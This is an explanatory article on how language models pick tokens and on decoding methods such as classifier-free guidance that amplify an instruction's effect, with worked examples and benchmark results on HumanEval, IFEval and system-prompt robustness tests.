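# Making language models follow instructions at decoding time, compared with greedy search, beam search and sampling

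## How a language model chooses its next token

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a score for each piece of text that could come next, based on everything written so far, including any request from a user. A decoding method uses those scores to pick one piece and add it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the next piece. Chatbots and coding assistants write their answers this way. The decoding method doesn't change the model, but different methods can produce quite different texts from the same scores.

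The best-known decoding methods are greedy decoding, beam search and sampling. None of them distinguishes an instruction from any other text. A newer family of methods tries to compensate by measuring how much the instruction changes the model's scores for possible next tokens and then amplifying that change. The newer methods are judged against the older ones, so it is useful to know exactly what the older ones do.

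### From text to scores to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or a part of a word. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, and Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts its size at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. For every token *v* in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score *z*, the logit. It condenses the whole preceding text into one long list of numbers, then multiplies that list entry by entry with a second list that belongs to the token, and adds up the products. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

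$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a user types, *Describe the sea in two words. Do not begin with "The".* Suppose also that only three tokens could realistically come first, with invented logits of 2.0 for "The", 1.5 for "Deep" and 0 for "Salt". The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 12.87. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.574 for "The", 0.348 for "Deep" and 0.078 for "Salt".

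Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. The logit for "The" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "Deep", and a difference of 0.5 always makes the higher-scoring token e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable as the other, whatever the remaining tokens' logits are.

After the first token the model computes new logits, which depend on what that token was. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities along the way. With invented figures for the second token, the example has seven possible answers:

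| Answer | Probability of first token | Probability of second token, given the first | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sea | 0.574 | 0.40 | 0.230 |
| The ocean | 0.574 | 0.35 | 0.201 |
| The waves | 0.574 | 0.25 | 0.144 |
| Deep blue | 0.348 | 0.85 | 0.296 |
| Deep water | 0.348 | 0.15 | 0.052 |
| Salt water | 0.078 | 0.70 | 0.054 |
| Salt spray | 0.078 | 0.30 | 0.023 |

### The same scores under different methods

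**Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable next token. It picks "The", then "sea", and stops with an answer whose probability is 0.230. That answer breaks the user's rule and is less probable than "Deep blue", at 0.296. Three decent continuations split the probability after "The", while nearly all the probability after "Deep" goes to "blue". Greedy decoding picks "The" without comparing these continuations. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), notes that greedy search can overlook high-probability words that are reachable only through a lower-probability one.

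**Beam search** reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts at each step. The number it keeps is called the beam width. With a width of 2, the first step keeps "The" and "Deep" and drops "Salt". The second step extends both texts with every possible token, which gives five candidates, and keeps the best two, "Deep blue" (0.296) and "The sea" (0.230). The search ends there and returns "Deep blue".

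Programs add the logarithms of probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the product over a few hundred tokens becomes too small for a computer to store. The log-probability of "Deep blue" is −1.055 − 0.163 = −1.218, and that of "The sea" is −0.555 − 0.916 = −1.471. "Deep blue" is more probable because its total is closer to zero. Every extra token makes the total more negative, so longer texts tend to score lower. Many programs therefore divide the total by some power of the text's length.

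Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding. A wider beam takes more computation, because the model has to score several texts at each step, and it still isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. If the best answer had started with "Salt", a beam of width 2 would have discarded it at the first step.

**Sampling** picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities. Aboulalaâ pictures a dart thrown at a line of length 1, which is cut into one piece per token. If the pieces are arranged from most to least probable and the dart lands at 0.95 both times, the first throw hits "Salt", because "The" covers the line up to 0.574 and "Deep" covers the next part up to 0.922. The second throw hits "spray". The resulting answer has a probability of 0.023, so plain sampling will produce it about once in 43 tries.

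Two adjustments can reduce how often sampling picks an unlikely token. **Temperature** divides every logit by a number *T* before the softmax. A *T* below 1 widens the gaps between logits, making the most likely token more likely, and a *T* above 1 narrows them. As *T* approaches 0, the result approaches greedy decoding. **Nucleus sampling**, also called top-p sampling, removes unlikely tokens altogether. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defines the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The method discards all other tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from them. With *p* = 0.9, the first nucleus consists of "The" and "Deep", whose probabilities add up to 0.922.

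| First token | Logit | Plain sampling (*T* = 1) | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 2 | Nucleus, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2.0 | 0.574 | 0.721 | 0.466 | 0.622 |
| Deep | 1.5 | 0.348 | 0.265 | 0.363 | 0.378 |
| Salt | 0.0 | 0.078 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0 |

Under nucleus sampling, the random draw of 0.95 selects "Deep". For the second token, "blue" has a probability of only 0.85, which is below the threshold, so the nucleus also includes "water", and the second draw selects it. The same set of scores therefore produces "The sea" with greedy decoding, "Deep blue" with beam search, "Salt spray" with plain sampling and "Deep water" with nucleus sampling.

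Discarding the tail matters more in a real vocabulary than in one of three tokens, because tens of thousands of poor candidates each have a small probability, and together these add up. Aboulalaâ takes 3% as a typical total. At that rate, plain sampling is almost certain to draw at least one implausible token in a 500-token answer (about 15 on average), and everything after a bad token builds on it. The nucleus also changes size with the context. It may shrink to a single token where the continuation is obvious and grow to hundreds where many words would fit, whereas a fixed cut-off such as "the best 50 tokens" always keeps the same number.

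### An instruction is only earlier text

Three of the four answers above follow the rule against beginning with "The", but none of the methods used the rule to choose an answer. Beam search returned "Deep blue" because that answer had the highest total. If "sea" had followed "The" with a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.40, "The sea" would have reached 0.344, and beam search would have broken the rule too. Plain sampling breaks the rule in 57% of draws, nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 in 62%, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 in 72%. The last two rates are higher because both methods shift probability towards the most likely token, which here is the forbidden "The".

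The instruction can affect the next token only through the logits, which the model calculates from all the preceding text. "Do not begin with 'The'" is one sentence in that text. Suppose that without it the logits would be 2.8 for "The", 1.3 for "Deep" and 0 for "Salt". The softmax then gives "The" a probability of 0.779 and "Deep" 0.174. Adding the sentence lowers the probability of "The" to 0.574 and doubles that of "Deep" to 0.348, as the gap between their logits shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5.

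The sentence closed two thirds of the gap between the scores of "Deep" and "The". But greedy decoding picks "The" with or without the sentence, so a user who sees only the output could reasonably conclude that the model had ignored the request.

A formula from Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, makes the same point in general terms. They treat a decoding method as a way of choosing a probability distribution *q* over the next token, and they write many of the common methods as solutions of one problem:

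$$\max_q \; \sum_v q(v)\, s(v) \;-\; \lambda\, \Omega(q)$$

Here *s*(*v*) is the model's score for token *v*, and Ω is a penalty on the shape of the distribution, with weight λ. With λ = 0, all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, which is greedy decoding. If Ω is the negative entropy, which penalises distributions that concentrate on few tokens, the solution is the softmax with temperature λ. Restricting which tokens *q* may use gives the methods that cut off the tail of the distribution. The user's instruction has no separate term and affects the choice only through *s*, where its influence is mixed with that of the rest of the prompt and the general patterns of written English.

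To make a model follow instructions better, people usually change *s* itself, by training the model further or rewording the prompt. A decoding method can also compute the scores with and without the instruction and enlarge the difference, as the methods in the following sections do.

Models still often follow instructions, because when training has made the right token much more probable than any other, all the decoding methods pick it nearly every time. Errors are more likely when the right token and a wrong one have similar probabilities, which happens many times in a long answer under several constraints.

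### Where the standard methods are in use

Greedy decoding remains common in research, where repeatability matters. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), an experiment on how changes to the tests shown in a prompt affect the resulting program, used greedy decoding for all 57,000 of its outputs. Because greedy decoding doesn't sample randomly, a difference between two outputs probably comes from the difference between their prompts. Google also used greedy decoding in its technical report on its Gemini models, according to Wang and colleagues.

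Beam search is still used in translation, speech recognition and summarization, where the input largely fixes the output. Aboulalaâ describes it as largely abandoned for conversation and creative writing as of 2026. The reasons go back to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and ran beam search with a width of 32. Within a few lines, the output was just the name of a Mexican university, repeated. Plain sampling from the same opening produced nonsense about Bolivian cattle. The researchers also found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it recurs, so beam search, which looks for probable text, tends to stay in a loop once it enters one.

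*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that greedy decoding and beam search still produced heavy repetition when the basic version of Meta's Llama 2 wrote open-ended text, but far less in the version Meta had trained further as a chat assistant. The chat version also spread its probability over fewer tokens. On news text, its next-token distribution had an average entropy (a measure of that spread) of 0.52, compared with 2.37 for the basic version. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one token, the choice of decoding method makes little difference.

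According to Aboulalaâ, chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use nucleus sampling by default, usually combined with a temperature. Developers who build on these companies' models are losing the ability to adjust these settings. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onward, Google ignores any temperature or *p* that a developer sends, and it plans to return an error for such requests in future generations. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* repeats the rule for that model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any setting other than the default, according to the *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation page for LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many companies' models.

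Google advises developers who want more predictable output to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that precedes a conversation. Like other earlier text, these rules shift the scores, or logits, that the model gives to possible next tokens. Changing the decoding rule itself requires access to the logits, which in practice mostly means using a model whose weights anyone can download and run.

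### How researchers score the results

Comparing decoding methods requires tasks that a computer can grade as success or failure. Three sets of such tasks matter most for instruction amplification, and two of them involve programming.

**HumanEval** is a set of 164 Python programming problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote them by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, so that the solutions would not already be in the training data. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. A program counts as correct if it passes all the problem's tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. A later version, HumanEval+, adds more tests to catch incorrect programs that pass the original ones.

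The usual score is **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of *k* generated programs is correct. Simply generating *k* programs per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible selections of *k* programs that contain no correct one. With 10 programs of which 3 are correct, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no correct program, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 0.53. For *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, and under greedy decoding, which yields one program per problem, pass@1 is just the share of problems solved.

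The choice of *k* in pass@*k* affects which decoding settings score best. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100. The higher temperature helps with a hundred attempts because it makes them more varied, whereas near-identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

**LiveCodeBench** (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of models having seen the answers in training. It collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records each contest's date, so testers can use only problems newer than a model's training data. A program counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests, about 17 per problem in the first edition, and the score is pass@1.

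Both programming sets have become easy for the strongest models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that frontier models score 95% or more on HumanEval and attributes most of the remaining errors to flaws in the data. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, argues that even HumanEval+ problems have probably leaked into training data. *BenchEvolver* (2026) classed 57 of 80 hard problems from the sixth release of LiveCodeBench as saturated for frontier models. The two sets can still show differences between decoding methods on smaller models, but a gain there is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, which have almost no room left to improve on these problems.

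**IFEval**, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), directly tests whether a model follows instructions. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more constraints that a short program can check. The 25 kinds of constraint include a minimum number of words, a required keyword, an answer entirely in lowercase, and no commas. The instruction-level score is the share of constraints met, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts with every constraint met. An answer that meets two of its three constraints gets credit for those two at the instruction level and no credit at the prompt level. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it met 83.6% of the constraints, but it met every constraint in only 76.9% of the prompts.

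Those two figures use strict checking. Loose checking also accepts an answer that would pass with its formatting asterisks, first line or last line removed. This allows for openings such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also let through a real violation, such as an answer that meets the word limit only once a line is removed. Both versions test only the constraints, so nonsense text with no commas would satisfy a ban on commas.

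## Classifier-free guidance: comparing the model with and without the prompt

Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice at every step, once on the full prompt and once on the prompt without the instruction. It subtracts the second set of logits from the first to isolate the instruction's effect, called the instruction signal. It then adds a multiple of this signal to the full-prompt logits and picks the next token by any of the usual methods.

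The name comes from image generation. Early systems used a separate program, called a classifier, to judge how well a half-finished picture fitted a description and to push the picture towards it. Classifier-free guidance instead compared the image model's own predictions with and without the description, as *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought the technique to text models as a general tool. A revised version of their paper appeared at a conference (Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues, 2024). Work on keeping a model faithful to a document had introduced the same formula a month before the first version, but Sanchez and colleagues tried it on a much wider range of prompts.

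Image models need special training to work without a description, but language models can work without a prompt with no special training because they can continue any text, including text with its beginning removed.

### Deriving the formula

Let *c* be the prompt and *w* a candidate for the next token. *P*(*w*) is the token's probability under the reduced prompt, and *P*(*w*|*c*) is its probability under the full prompt. Both also depend on the text written so far, which the notation leaves out. *P*(*c*|*w*) is the probability that the prompt was *c*, given that the next token is *w*. It is high for tokens that would be good evidence of the instruction. Guidance starts from the reduced-prompt distribution and multiplies in this evidence, raised to a power γ:

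$$\hat{P}(w) \propto P(w)\, P(c \mid w)^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 0, the prompt has no influence. With γ = 1, the result is the model's ordinary distribution under the full prompt, and with γ above 1, the prompt has more influence than usual.

Nobody has to build a classifier to get *P*(*c*|*w*). By Bayes' rule it equals *P*(*w*|*c*) *P*(*c*) / *P*(*w*), and *P*(*c*) is the same for every token, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled. Substituting gives

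$$\hat{P}(w) \propto \frac{P(w \mid c)^{\gamma}}{P(w)^{\gamma-1}}$$

or, in logarithms and up to a constant,

$$\log \hat{P}(w) = \log P(w) + \gamma\,\big[\log P(w \mid c) - \log P(w)\big]$$

This is the form in which Sanchez and colleagues state the method. It starts at the reduced prompt and takes γ steps towards the full one. The first of those steps arrives exactly at log *P*(*w*|*c*), which leaves γ − 1 steps beyond it. A log-probability is a logit minus a number that is the same for all tokens, and the softmax ignores such a number, so the formula also works on the logits directly:

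$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{reduced}}), \qquad \alpha = \gamma - 1$$

The bracketed term is the instruction signal, and α is its strength. In papers that use γ or ω, a value of 1.5 corresponds to α = 0.5, and a value of 1 means no guidance. *Progress by Pieces* (2025), which covers models that generate images token by token, uses *s* for α.

Once the program has chosen a token, it appends that token to both texts and runs the model on both again. The input to the reduced run leaves out the instruction but includes the answer so far. If the instruction was to write in rhyme and the first four lines rhyme, the reduced run will also predict a rhyme, and the signal for rhyming shrinks. The signal is therefore probably strongest early in an answer. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit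 Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*. They compared a model's predictions under a normal prompt with its predictions under one that asked for a wrong answer, and the gap was often large at the first token of the response.

The derivation covers one token at a time. Sanchez and colleagues multiply the steps together to get the same ratio for the whole text, but this formula is only approximately right. *Cola2* (2026) notes that reweighting each token doesn't guarantee the same reweighting of complete texts. At every step the program rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and the size of that correction depends on the tokens already chosen. Like greedy decoding, guidance also picks a first token without checking what could follow.

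### One token choice in numbers

In the earlier example, a user asked for two words about the sea and forbade the model to begin with "The". Greedy decoding picked "The" anyway. The logits with and without the rule are enough to work out what guidance would have done:

| First token | Logit without the rule | Logit with the rule | Instruction signal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
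| The | 2.8 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Deep | 1.3 | 1.5 | +0.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Salt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rule lowers the score of "The" by 0.8 and raises that of "Deep" by 0.2, so each unit of α shifts the gap between them by 1.0 in favor of "Deep". "The" starts 0.5 ahead, so the tokens tie at α = 0.5. At any greater strength, greedy decoding picks "Deep", which follows the rule. Sampling improves more gradually, with the probability of "The" falling from 0.574 without guidance to 0.339 at α = 1 and 0.163 at α = 2.

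In general, if token *a* leads token *b*, and the signal *s* is greater for *b* than for *a*, then *b* takes the lead once

$$\alpha > \frac{z_a - z_b}{s_b - s_a}$$

Guidance can only strengthen the effect that the instruction already has on the model's scores. If the instruction shifts those scores the wrong way, guidance makes the mistake worse.

A token that makes no sense can also have a large signal. Suppose the vocabulary includes a scrap of web code with a logit of −6 under the full prompt and −12 under the reduced one. The unguided model would produce it about once in 5,000 draws. But its signal is +6, so its logit rises to 0 at α = 1, level with "Salt", and to 6 at α = 2, where it would have a probability of 98%. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this weakness for the whole family of methods. Many implementations guard against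 it with a plausibility threshold, which rejects tokens whose probability under the unguided model is too low.

### When guidance only lowers the temperature

The formula can be rearranged as

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\left[\, z_{\text{full}} - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, z_{\text{reduced}} \right]$$

Multiplying logits by 1 + α is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/(1 + α), so guidance lowers the temperature. It also subtracts a fraction of the reduced-prompt logits, which penalises tokens the model would favour even with the reduced prompt.

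If the reduced prompt gives the model so little information that every token gets the same logit, guidance only lowers the temperature, because subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the probabilities. In the example, α = 1 would then be equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which raises the probability of the forbidden "The" from 0.574 to 0.721. A real reduced prompt never gives a perfectly flat distribution, but the flatter it is, the more guidance behaves like a temperature setting. Some image-generation researchers consider this the purpose of guidance. *Visual Generation Without Guidance* (2025), for example, describes it as an effective way to lower the sampling temperature.

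In text generation, a lower temperature can raise pass@1 by itself, as Chen and colleagues found on HumanEval. If adding guidance to sampling raises pass@1, the gain might therefore come only from an effect like that of lowering the temperature.

Greedy decoding avoids this problem. Lowering the temperature multiplies all logits by the same positive number, which keeps their order and so never changes the greedy choice. If guidance improves results under greedy decoding, the improvement must come from the subtraction of one prompt's logits from the other's.

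### Small gains on code

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on HumanEval with CodeGen, a family of programming models, and sampled at a temperature of 0.2. These are the results they print, in percent:

| Model and score | No guidance (γ = 1) | γ = 1.1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 1.75 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M, pass@1 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| 350M, pass@10 | 17.0 | 18.1 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 14.6 |
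| 350M, pass@100 | 22.0 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| 2B, pass@1 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| 2B, pass@10 | 25.5 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 26.2 | 22.4 |
| 2B, pass@100 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 29.2 | 28.6 | 24.4 |

Guidance improves pass@1 by at most 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.4 points for the larger, which is about one and two more problems solved out of 164. At γ = 2 both models do clearly worse than without guidance, and pass@100 falls at every strength. Guidance beats the baseline in only 10 of the 30 results above, although the original caption describes an increase "in nearly all cases".

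The paper also has a column for a model with 6 billion parameters, but every number in it is the same as in the 2B column, even in the 2024 version. The full tables in Sanchez and colleagues' appendix also match at every temperature, so they can't be used to work out which column is right. Most likely someone pasted in one model's results twice. The experiment is therefore evidence about two models, and nobody outside the team can tell whether the second has 2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

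Sanchez and colleagues attribute the losses at pass@100 to hard problems that the unguided model rarely solves. With guidance, the success rate on many of these fell to zero. They interpret the pattern as closer adherence to the prompt with slightly less variety. But lowering the temperature also raises pass@1 and lowers pass@100, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In the appendix, however, the table for the 2B model shows gains in pass@100 for γ up to 1.5 at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8, where the samples already vary more without guidance.

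The useful range of γ was similar on other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models solve by writing out their reasoning, mild guidance produced more answers in a valid format and more correct ones. Above γ = 1.5, the format stayed valid but the reasoning got worse. Guidance also helped on most of the short-answer benchmarks in the paper, but not on ARC (challenge) or Winogrande, and Sanchez and colleagues say they don't know why. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters scored 81% at γ = 1.5, compared with 77.9% for Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion.

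### The human study, and the price

Sanchez and colleagues got a more encouraging result with chatbots. They wrote 25 system prompts, such as a request to answer sadly or enthusiastically, and combined them at random with 46 user questions. For each of 1,740 combinations, a small chatbot, GPT4All-J, wrote one answer without guidance and one at a guidance strength picked at random from γ = 1 to γ = 6. The reduced prompt was the chatbot's default system prompt, so the comparison isolated the requested style. People who didn't know which answer was which then judged which one better followed the system prompt and which one better followed the user's question.

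The study collected 611 votes from 71 people. At γ = 3, the best setting, 75% of votes favored the guided answer for following the system prompt. For relevance to the user's question, 52% did, which is close to an even split, so the gain in style came with no visible loss of relevance. If the votes were spread evenly over the six guidance strengths, about 100 of them were for γ = 3. That is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the 75%, though the figure is probably an overestimate because it is the highest of six.

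The best strength is much higher than on code, where γ = 2 already made results worse. A likely reason is that the two system prompts differ in only a few words, so most tokens get nearly the same score in both runs and even a large γ changes those scores little. Human voters also tolerate flaws that would make code fail a unit test. In one of the paper's examples, at γ = 5, the system prompt asks for enthusiasm and the user asks about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The unguided answer is a dry summary, while the guided one opens with "Oh my goodness!" and explains that the company was "essentially hacking people's brains". The guided answer follows the system prompt but is a worse account of what happened.

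Sanchez and colleagues also found that guidance lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7, so the model was choosing among fewer plausible tokens. A lower temperature would have the same effect.

Running the model twice per token takes almost twice the computation of running it once, about as much as beam search with a width of 2. Sanchez and colleagues argue that this is justified because a guided model performs about as well as an unguided one with twice the parameters, which also takes about twice the computation to run. If that is right, guidance saves no computation compared with using the bigger model. It is attractive mainly when there is no bigger model or the bigger one doesn't fit in memory.

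### Contrasts with a document, a bad instruction or a weaker model

Guidance is one of several methods that subtract one prediction from another. *Training-Free Interventions* writes their common form as a weight times the log-probability from a preferred run, minus a weight times the log-probability from a reference run. The methods differ in what they use as the reference and in the two weights:

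| Method | Reference run | Weight on preferred run | Weight on reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | Same model, prompt removed or replaced | 1 + α | α |
| Context-aware decoding | Same model, supporting text removed | 1 + α | α |
| Instructive Decoding | Same model, instruction spoiled on purpose | 1 | ε |
| Contrastive decoding | A much smaller model | 1 | 1 |

**Context-aware decoding** appeared a month before classifier-free guidance for text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Trusting Your Evidence* to make models follow a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. One of their tests, MemoTrap, checks whether models follow instructions. The model has to write a quote that starts with "Better late than" and ends in the word "early". A model that has seen the proverb thousands of times tends to write "never" instead.

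This experiment used greedy decoding, so temperature can't explain the results. At α = 1, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 57.1% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 25.8% to 50.6% for the 30-billion version. When the researchers replaced the true answer in a document with a different name, the larger model gave the substituted name 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. This is the best early evidence that amplifying part of a prompt has an effect that ordinary decoding settings can't produce.

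Those LLaMA models, however, had not been trained to follow instructions. FLAN-T5, which had, gained much less on MemoTrap, where its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 82.0% to 88.7%. On ordinary questions, where the document agreed with the facts, it dropped from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi, Han and colleagues attribute to FLAN-T5 having been trained on the same question set. They also report better news summaries from all eight models they tested, but they used nucleus sampling there, so part of that gain could again be a temperature effect.

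**Instructive Decoding** (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares the real instruction with a bad one. Kim and colleagues tried deleting the instruction, randomly cutting parts of it and shuffling the rest, replacing it with random words, and replacing it with an order to always do the opposite of what is asked. They subtract ε times the logits for the bad instruction from the logits for the real one, usually with ε = 0.3. Dividing the result by 1 − ε gives the guidance formula with α = ε/(1 − ε), and under greedy decoding the two produce the same output because the division doesn't change how the tokens rank. So ε = 0.3 is the same as α = 0.43, or γ = 1.43. Results were stable for ε between 0.1 and 0.4, and worse above that. This range corresponds to γ between about 1.1 and 1.7, close to what worked on HumanEval and GSM8K.

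They mostly used greedy decoding and scored the answers by their overlap with a reference answer (Rouge-L, from 0 to 100) on 119 kinds of task that were new to the models:

| Model | Normal decoding | Instruction deleted | "Opposite" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct, 770M | 41.10 | 41.79 | 42.21 |
| Tk-Instruct, 3B | 45.36 | 46.35 | 46.69 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11B | 46.01 | 47.29 | 47.43 |
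| OpenSNI, 7B | 48.05 | 49.04 | 49.47 |
| Alpaca, 7B | 23.61 | 31.21 | 31.38 |

The "opposite" instruction scores highest in every row, but it beats plain deletion by less than half a point, so most of the benefit comes from having a comparison at all. The large gain is for Alpaca, which had not trained on this collection of tasks and started from a low score. When the prompt included two worked examples, Alpaca's normal score rose to 37.06, and the best variant added only 1.7 points.

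Scores also fell on some tasks, which the averages don't show. With the "opposite" instruction, OpenSNI's score fell from 43.33 to 34.56 on word analogies and from 51.83 to 42.51 on coreference resolution (working out who or what a word such as "she" or "it" refers to).

**Contrastive decoding** is the oldest of the four and does not involve instructions. In *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), Li, Holtzman and colleagues gave the same text to a large model and a small one, with 13 billion and 125 million parameters in one example, and looked for continuations to which the large model assigned a much higher probability than the small one did. The idea is that small models are especially prone to repetition and drift, so subtracting their predictions removes some of both from the large model's output. Readers judged the results more coherent than text from nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as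 they judged them less coherent.

With equal weights on the two runs, only the difference between their scores determines how tokens rank. Guidance approaches this ranking as α grows without limit. The difference alone is unsafe because it can favor tokens that are very unlikely. In one example, the highest-ranked token was "NetMessage", to which the large model gave a probability of three in a billion. It ranked first because the small model's probability was tens of thousands of times lower still. Li, Holtzman and colleagues therefore added the plausibility threshold that later methods borrowed.

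### A test on system prompts in 2025

The models in the experiments above were small or poorly trained by later standards. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried guidance on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained extensively to follow instructions. They then trained the model further on realistic system prompts, using examples of good answers and pairs of better and worse ones, and tried guidance again. The reduced prompt left out the system prompt or, in one variant, only its rules. They also applied a plausibility threshold.

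Five tests measured how well the model kept to its system prompt. System-IFEval takes the checkable constraints from IFEval and moves them from the user's message into the system prompt. The distractor test fills the conversation with examples of unrelated tasks. The handwritten test mixes requests that fit the system prompt with requests that conflict with it, and in TensorTrust and S-RuLES users try to trick the model into breaking its rules. Scores are in percent, with the γ that gave the best result in brackets:

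| Test | Meta's model, no guidance | Meta's model, best guidance | Further trained, no guidance | Further trained, best guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-IFEval | 66.6 | 77.2 (1.9) | 84.0 | 85.1 (1.5) |
| Distractors | 63.3 | 78.8 (1.6) | 81.3 | 83.9 (2.0) |
| Handwritten | 51.9 | 57.7 (1.7) | 66.5 | 68.2 (1.3) |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 | 61.0 (2.0) | 77.8 | 79.7 (1.2) |
| S-RuLES | 62.3 | 64.0 (1.6) | 85.3 | 86.6 (1.2) |

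Guidance gives Meta's model large gains on System-IFEval and on distractors, where the 95% confidence intervals of the guided and unguided scores don't overlap. On the other three tests they do. Most of the System-IFEval gain is already present at γ = 1.2. After further training, guidance adds 1 to 3 points even at the best of ten strengths, all within the margin of error. The further trained model without guidance beats the original model with guidance on every test, and it needs only one run per token.

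Mu and colleagues also tried putting the System-IFEval constraints at the start of the user's message instead of in the system prompt. Meta's model then scored 77.9% without guidance, slightly more than the best guided score. On this test, guidance mostly made up for the model giving too little weight to the system prompt, and a developer who is free to move the text can get the same benefit without the extra computation.

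Mu and colleagues were somewhat surprised that guidance works at all, since the adjusted scores are unlike anything the model produced in training. They suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanism for obeying system prompts. That would fit the pattern across all these experiments, in which guidance helps most when a model has learned to respond to an instruction but responds too weakly.

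### Where guidance is in use

Anyone who runs an open model can use guidance. According to Sanchez and colleagues, it is part of Hugging Face's software library and llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that guidance is standard in text-to-image systems but not widely adopted for running language models. For models that answer questions about pictures, they say this is because it doesn't reliably improve results.

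Classifier-free guidance is used more in diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill in the tokens over many passes instead of writing from left to right. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) tested one of them, LLaDA-Instruct, on 13 groups of 200 prompts, some of them from IFEval. In every group, some prompts succeeded only with guidance, some succeeded only without it, and for others it made no difference. Moderate guidance could make the text more fluent, but strong guidance could make it less fluent.

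## Selective Prompt Anchoring: amplifying chosen parts of a coding request

Selective Prompt Anchoring uses the same formula as classifier-free guidance but amplifies only chosen words of the prompt. In a programming request, it usually amplifies the plain-language description of what the program should do and leaves any code and example tests as they are. Tian and Zhang (2025) developed the method in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* to fix a weakness they call attention dilution, in which a model attends less to the request as it writes more code.

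### Attention dilution

To compute the next token, a model gives each earlier token a weight that controls how much the token contributes to the result. These weights, called attention, add up to 1. Tian and Zhang measured how much of the total goes to the prompt:

$$\text{prompt share} = \frac{\text{attention to the prompt}}{\text{attention to the prompt} + \text{attention to the code so far}}$$

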